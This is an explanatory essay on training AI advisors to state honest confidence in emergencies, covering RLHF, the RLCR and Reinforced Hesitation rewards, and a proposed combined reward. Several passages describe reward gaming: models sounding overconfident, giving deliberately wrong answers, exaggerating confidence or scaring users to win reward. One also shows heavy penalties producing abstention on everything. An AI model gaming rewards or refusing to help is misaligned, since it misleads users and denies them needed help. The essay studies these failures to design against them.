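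An AI advisor can respect a person's agency without listing options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model should instead mention consequences the person may have overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email.

The friend in the restaurant has no time to reflect, whereas an email can wait. Her aim is also clear, so an advisor that tells her to use the injector is choosing only how to achieve it. That seems consistent with the Spec. The warning applies more directly to the patient deciding about a blood thinner, because the advisor would have to guess how much the patient fears a bleed.

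Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Neither rules nor virtues determine how sure an advisor must be before it tells someone to inject adrenaline. A model also might not follow its guidance. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

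### What preference training rewards

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the chatbot's reward. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters favour comprehensive, confident answers and mark down admissions of doubt, so models learn to sound sure whether or not they are right.

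DeVilling's paper is a philosophical argument without new data, but the mechanism it proposes is plausible. Raters who can't check the facts can judge only how an answer reads. If they preferred the confident version of an answer 60% of the time, training would favour confident wording for wrong answers as much as for right ones. DeVilling cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' for quality and empathy, although nobody independently checked the replies for accuracy.

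*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) gives more direct evidence on how confident wording affects readers. The researchers first had three models answer thousands of exam questions and state how sure they were. They then showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and had them choose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer themselves.

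| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to expect that people have become less sensitive to wording. The figures in the two rows come from different questions, so multiplying them gives only a rough idea of how often people would rely on a wrong answer stated confidently.

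People relied even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones, so they treat an instruction with no stated confidence as at least as reliable as one stated with certainty. DeVilling points out that a model can have an accurate internal estimate that it is 70% likely to be right and still state every answer flatly, which misleads people about three answers in ten.

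Hedges reduced reliance, but by different amounts in different languages. GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese were mostly weak, yet people relied on weakly worded answers more in Japanese than in English. So "I think" won't necessarily make everyone equally careful. In an emergency, a sign the person can check, such as "if she is no better after five minutes", probably works more consistently across languages than a hedge.

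A single reply can be both overconfident and too hedged. Nearly all the chatbot replies that Reis examined advised seeing a professional, even when the question was minor. A rater could easily like both a confident diagnosis and the polite disclaimer below it. To discourage both faults, the reward has to depend on how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### A reward for honest confidence

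Many recent models also train on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing for the same reason that most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a small change called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

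reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Suppose the answer is right with probability p. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is:

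p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, and negative otherwise. A model that states q = p therefore has an expected reward of p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The table applies this to an advisor choosing between emergency actions.

| Recommendation | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
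|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest action, honest | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Likeliest action, overconfident | 60% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Likeliest action, hedged too much | 60% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Second-likeliest action, honest | 25% | 25% | 0.06 |
| Deliberately wrong action | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The training penalizes excessive hedging as much as overconfidence of the same size, so the model can't avoid a penalty by understating its confidence, as a person giving defensive advice might.

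The point for correctness is essential because, with the Brier term alone, the honest 60% recommendation would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could teach models to give wrong answers on purpose.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no limit. If it replaced the Brier term, a model whose best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right would score higher on average by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

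### Does the reward work?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so high confidence was often unwarranted. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

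| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, which is what it would get by claiming to be certain every time. RLCR almost eliminated that calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

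Rewarding honesty reduced error much more than asking for it. When the researchers told the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still just 0.09 when it skipped that reasoning, and its responses were less than half as long. This version would suit an advisor in an emergency, because the user wouldn't have to wait for the model to write out its reasoning about uncertainty.

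The results on other question sets are less reassuring. A gap of 21 points is better than 46, but it is too large for someone deciding whether to act on a recommendation. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, like an advisor who is 70% sure the friend should use the injector and, when asked again, 60% sure she should use only an antihistamine.

Damani and colleagues also got a usable confidence figure without retraining, by using a separate model to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. The separate model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, not far behind RLCR, but this method meant running two large models instead of one.

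RLCR also doesn't set how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that honestly reports its confidence p has an expected reward of p², which is never below zero, so if abstaining earned 0, the model would never gain by abstaining. Someone still has to choose a minimum confidence for giving advice.

### Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) builds that minimum confidence into the reward. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a model with the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets, in which a wrong answer loses points and "I don't know" earns 0. The higher the penalty for a wrong answer, the surer the model has to be for answering to score better on average than "I don't know".

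The researchers first tested whether models would follow such a rule if a prompt explained it. They gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for each error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. With one point for a correct answer and a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that never answers averages 0. Newer models may respond better, but these results suggest that writing "lives are at stake" in an advisor's instructions may not make it careful.

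Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%. The model had learned which puzzles it was likely to get wrong, so it abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easy ones.

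A high penalty was riskier. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles for a time, then recovered and abstained on only about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. This counts as a safe result under the reward, but a friend holding an adrenaline pen would get no help.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same trade-off on difficult mathematics problems.

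| Penalty for an error in training | Right | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | About 34% |

The mild penalty nearly halved errors and cut right answers by only one percentage point. The heavier one cut errors by another 3.5 percentage points but cut right answers by about 25. If silence loses no points, the more cautious model is the better choice only when a wrong answer loses more than about 7 points. If silence loses 1 point, as in the earlier example of a grader for emergency advice, a wrong answer would have to lose more than about 15.

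Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of error penalties, stating the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately for each penalty. This is a drawback for a general chatbot, which has to answer both quiz questions and questions about overdoses. A model that reports its confidence, as in RLCR, would let the developer apply a different threshold to each kind of question. But in the mathematics experiment, models trained for a particular penalty scored better than an RLCR-style model whenever errors were penalized.

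Users can also ask again after a model says "I don't know." On the logic puzzles, the researchers repeated the question whenever the model with a penalty of 1 abstained. After up to 64 attempts, it was right on 92.5% of the puzzles instead of 77.5%, but it also gave more wrong answers. A frightened user who keeps typing "just tell me what to do" would similarly turn some justified abstentions into guesses.

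### Acting before the sentence ends

These methods address whether to answer, but not when. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) describes a system that lets a robot act while a person is still speaking. Suppose a 21-word request begins with "Could you grab the red cup", then describes where the cup is and adds some polite phrases. If there is only one red cup on the table, the robot has enough information after the sixth word, more than four seconds before the person finishes speaking.

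After each word a person says, a robot's language model estimates the probability that each object on the table is the one the speaker means. The system then adjusts these probabilities so that objects given a 90% probability are the right ones about 90% of the time. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the robot commits to that object. Otherwise it waits for the next word, and if no object has reached the threshold by the end of the sentence, it asks which one the speaker meant.

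The training examples teach the model when to be unsure. In "pick up the black block on the right", the number of objects that fit the description might fall from four to three at "black", to two at "block" and to one at "right". Like the model that Damani and colleagues trained, this one learns partly by reinforcement from proper scoring rules, so while two objects still fit, it scores best by giving each a probability of 50%.

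With familiar wording and a threshold of 90%, the system chose correctly for 99.8% of clear instructions and never chose wrongly. It saved an average of 0.79 seconds. When the instructions instead contained new synonyms such as "crimson" or simulated speech-recognition errors, the system chose correctly in 56% to 77% of cases and wrongly in 4% to 5%. Simple keyword matching never chose wrongly on these instructions, but it chose correctly in only 30% to 47% of cases because it ignored every word outside its vocabulary.

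The most useful finding comes from Khan, who compared making the final adjustment of the probabilities with words the model had seen in training and with words it had not. The table shows the results on a third set of words, which was new in both cases.

| Words used to adjust the probabilities | Correct choices | Wrong choices | Accuracy when the robot committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 65.0% | 15.2% | 81% |
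| New to the model | 59.0% | 5.0% | 92% |

Calibrating the model on words from its training tripled its wrong choices on unfamiliar language, although it looked slightly better when Khan tested it on familiar language. A developer who tested only familiar language would have picked the worse version. An emergency advisor could fail in the same way if its developers calibrated it on textbook descriptions of symptoms and frightened people described theirs in their own words.

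Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% changed no decisions, because the model's probability usually jumped past both levels at the same word. The model also made some errors with very high confidence, which a threshold can't remove.

Khan's test used typed instructions about a few coloured objects, with no real speakers or physical robot. Khan's system also never revises a choice. ACAS X, by contrast, can commit early partly because it reassesses its command every second. An ordered plan gives a person a similar chance to recover.

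### From checkable answers to emergency advice

Each of these experiments used questions with known answers. A program can check the answer to a sum or a puzzle immediately, as often as training requires. Emergency advice can't be checked this way, because nobody sees what would have happened if the person had done something else. A patient can recover after bad advice or die after good advice, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the advice was good.

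Even if bystander CPR doubles survival from 6% to 12%, as assumed earlier, researchers would need about 350 emergencies with each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model learning from survival alone would need an enormous number of emergencies and would give bad advice in many of them.

A trained judge model can sometimes replace the answer key as the source of rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a large model to estimate the probability that a smaller model's answer was correct, and used that probability as the reward. The judge was calibrated on 1,024 labelled answers, then used to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. Qwen's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the judge's estimates caused most of the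 improvement.

The approach is worth trying, since physicians could label a thousand pieces of emergency advice. But the judge did worse on hard problems, where help would matter most. When the small model usually failed a problem, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The researchers could detect this overconfidence because they had an answer key. Doctors often disagree about hard cases, as they did about 217 cases in AcuityBench, so a judge of medical advice could be overconfident without anyone noticing.

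Another gap is that the models in these training experiments were far smaller than the chatbots people consult, and larger models may respond differently to the same rewards. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set that the model had not trained on. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts and has one correct option, while Bean and colleagues found that real users often leave facts out and may not act on the answer.

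### A proposal for a combined reward

A reward for emergency advice could combine what the person does, how long they take and how honest the advisor was about its confidence. The following formula is a proposal that nobody has tested:

reward = v(t) × R − h × H − w × (q − c)²

- R is 1 if the person ends up taking the right action, and 0 otherwise.
- v(t) is the share of the action's value that remains at the time t when they take it.
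- H is 1 if they take a harmful action, and h is how bad that harm is.
- q is the advisor's stated confidence in its recommendation, and c is 1 if a panel of experts judges the recommendation right and 0 if not.
- w is the weight on honest confidence.

If the advisor abstains, the last term is zero and the person acts alone. The formula needs no separate penalty for silence or long lists, because it already captures how they affect what the person does and when. Abstaining scores well if an expert does well without help, while v(t) falls if a novice spends 45 seconds comparing four options. For an ordered plan, developers should keep measuring until the person has finished the second step or no longer needs it.

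Developers could collect the data in simulated emergencies, such as the mock cardiac arrests that Gundry and colleagues used. Training requires far more attempts than volunteers could provide, so most attempts would have to use simulated users based on the volunteers' behaviour.

A model could exploit this reward by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose its best action is right 60% of the time, and the person acts after 5 seconds, when 97.5% of the value remains. If the model says it is 60% sure, 75% of people follow its advice, and if it says it is 95% sure, 90% do. Assume also that people who don't follow the advice gain nothing, wrong actions do no harm, and w is 0.5.

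| Stated confidence | Value of people's actions | Penalty for confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.439 | 0.120 | 0.319 |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 0.527 | 0.181 | 0.345 |

Training rewards the exaggeration because more people follow the advice. In this example more of them also do the right thing, but the exaggeration can still cause harm. The advisor would learn to exaggerate in other cases too, including those where a doubtful user would have noticed its mistake.

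Raising w above about 0.72 gives honesty the higher reward in this example, but a high weight creates another problem. Suppose w is 0.8, the advisor's best action is 30% likely to be right, and half of people follow it. The expected reward is about −0.02, so the advisor would score higher by recommending something useless with 0% confidence.

A safer design would take the confidence figure from a separate model trained only on the experts' judgements, so that the figure could never rise because a reply persuaded people. Developers would still have to check the wording around the figure. They could ask readers how certain each reply sounds, as Rathi and colleagues did, and penalise replies that sound more certain than the figure justifies.

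The model could also recommend something so vague that it is nearly always right, such as "get help quickly". Its high confidence would then be justified, but the person would still have to work out what to do. The first term limits this, since a person who gets vague advice will often act late or wrongly. The experts should also count a recommendation as right only if it names a specific action.

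Rewarding speed gives a model an incentive to skip useful questions or frighten people into acting. Saying "She will die unless you do this now" might cut several seconds from the response time, whatever the true risk. The model could also be rewarded for sending everyone to hospital, unless H counts the harm of unnecessary ambulance journeys.

Simulated users are perhaps the weakest part of the proposal. A model that practises on them millions of times may learn phrases that get simulated users to follow its advice but mean nothing to a real person. Developers should therefore test the finished advisor on new volunteers. Khan's results suggest that they should also calibrate its confidence using emergencies, and ways of describing them, that were not in its training.
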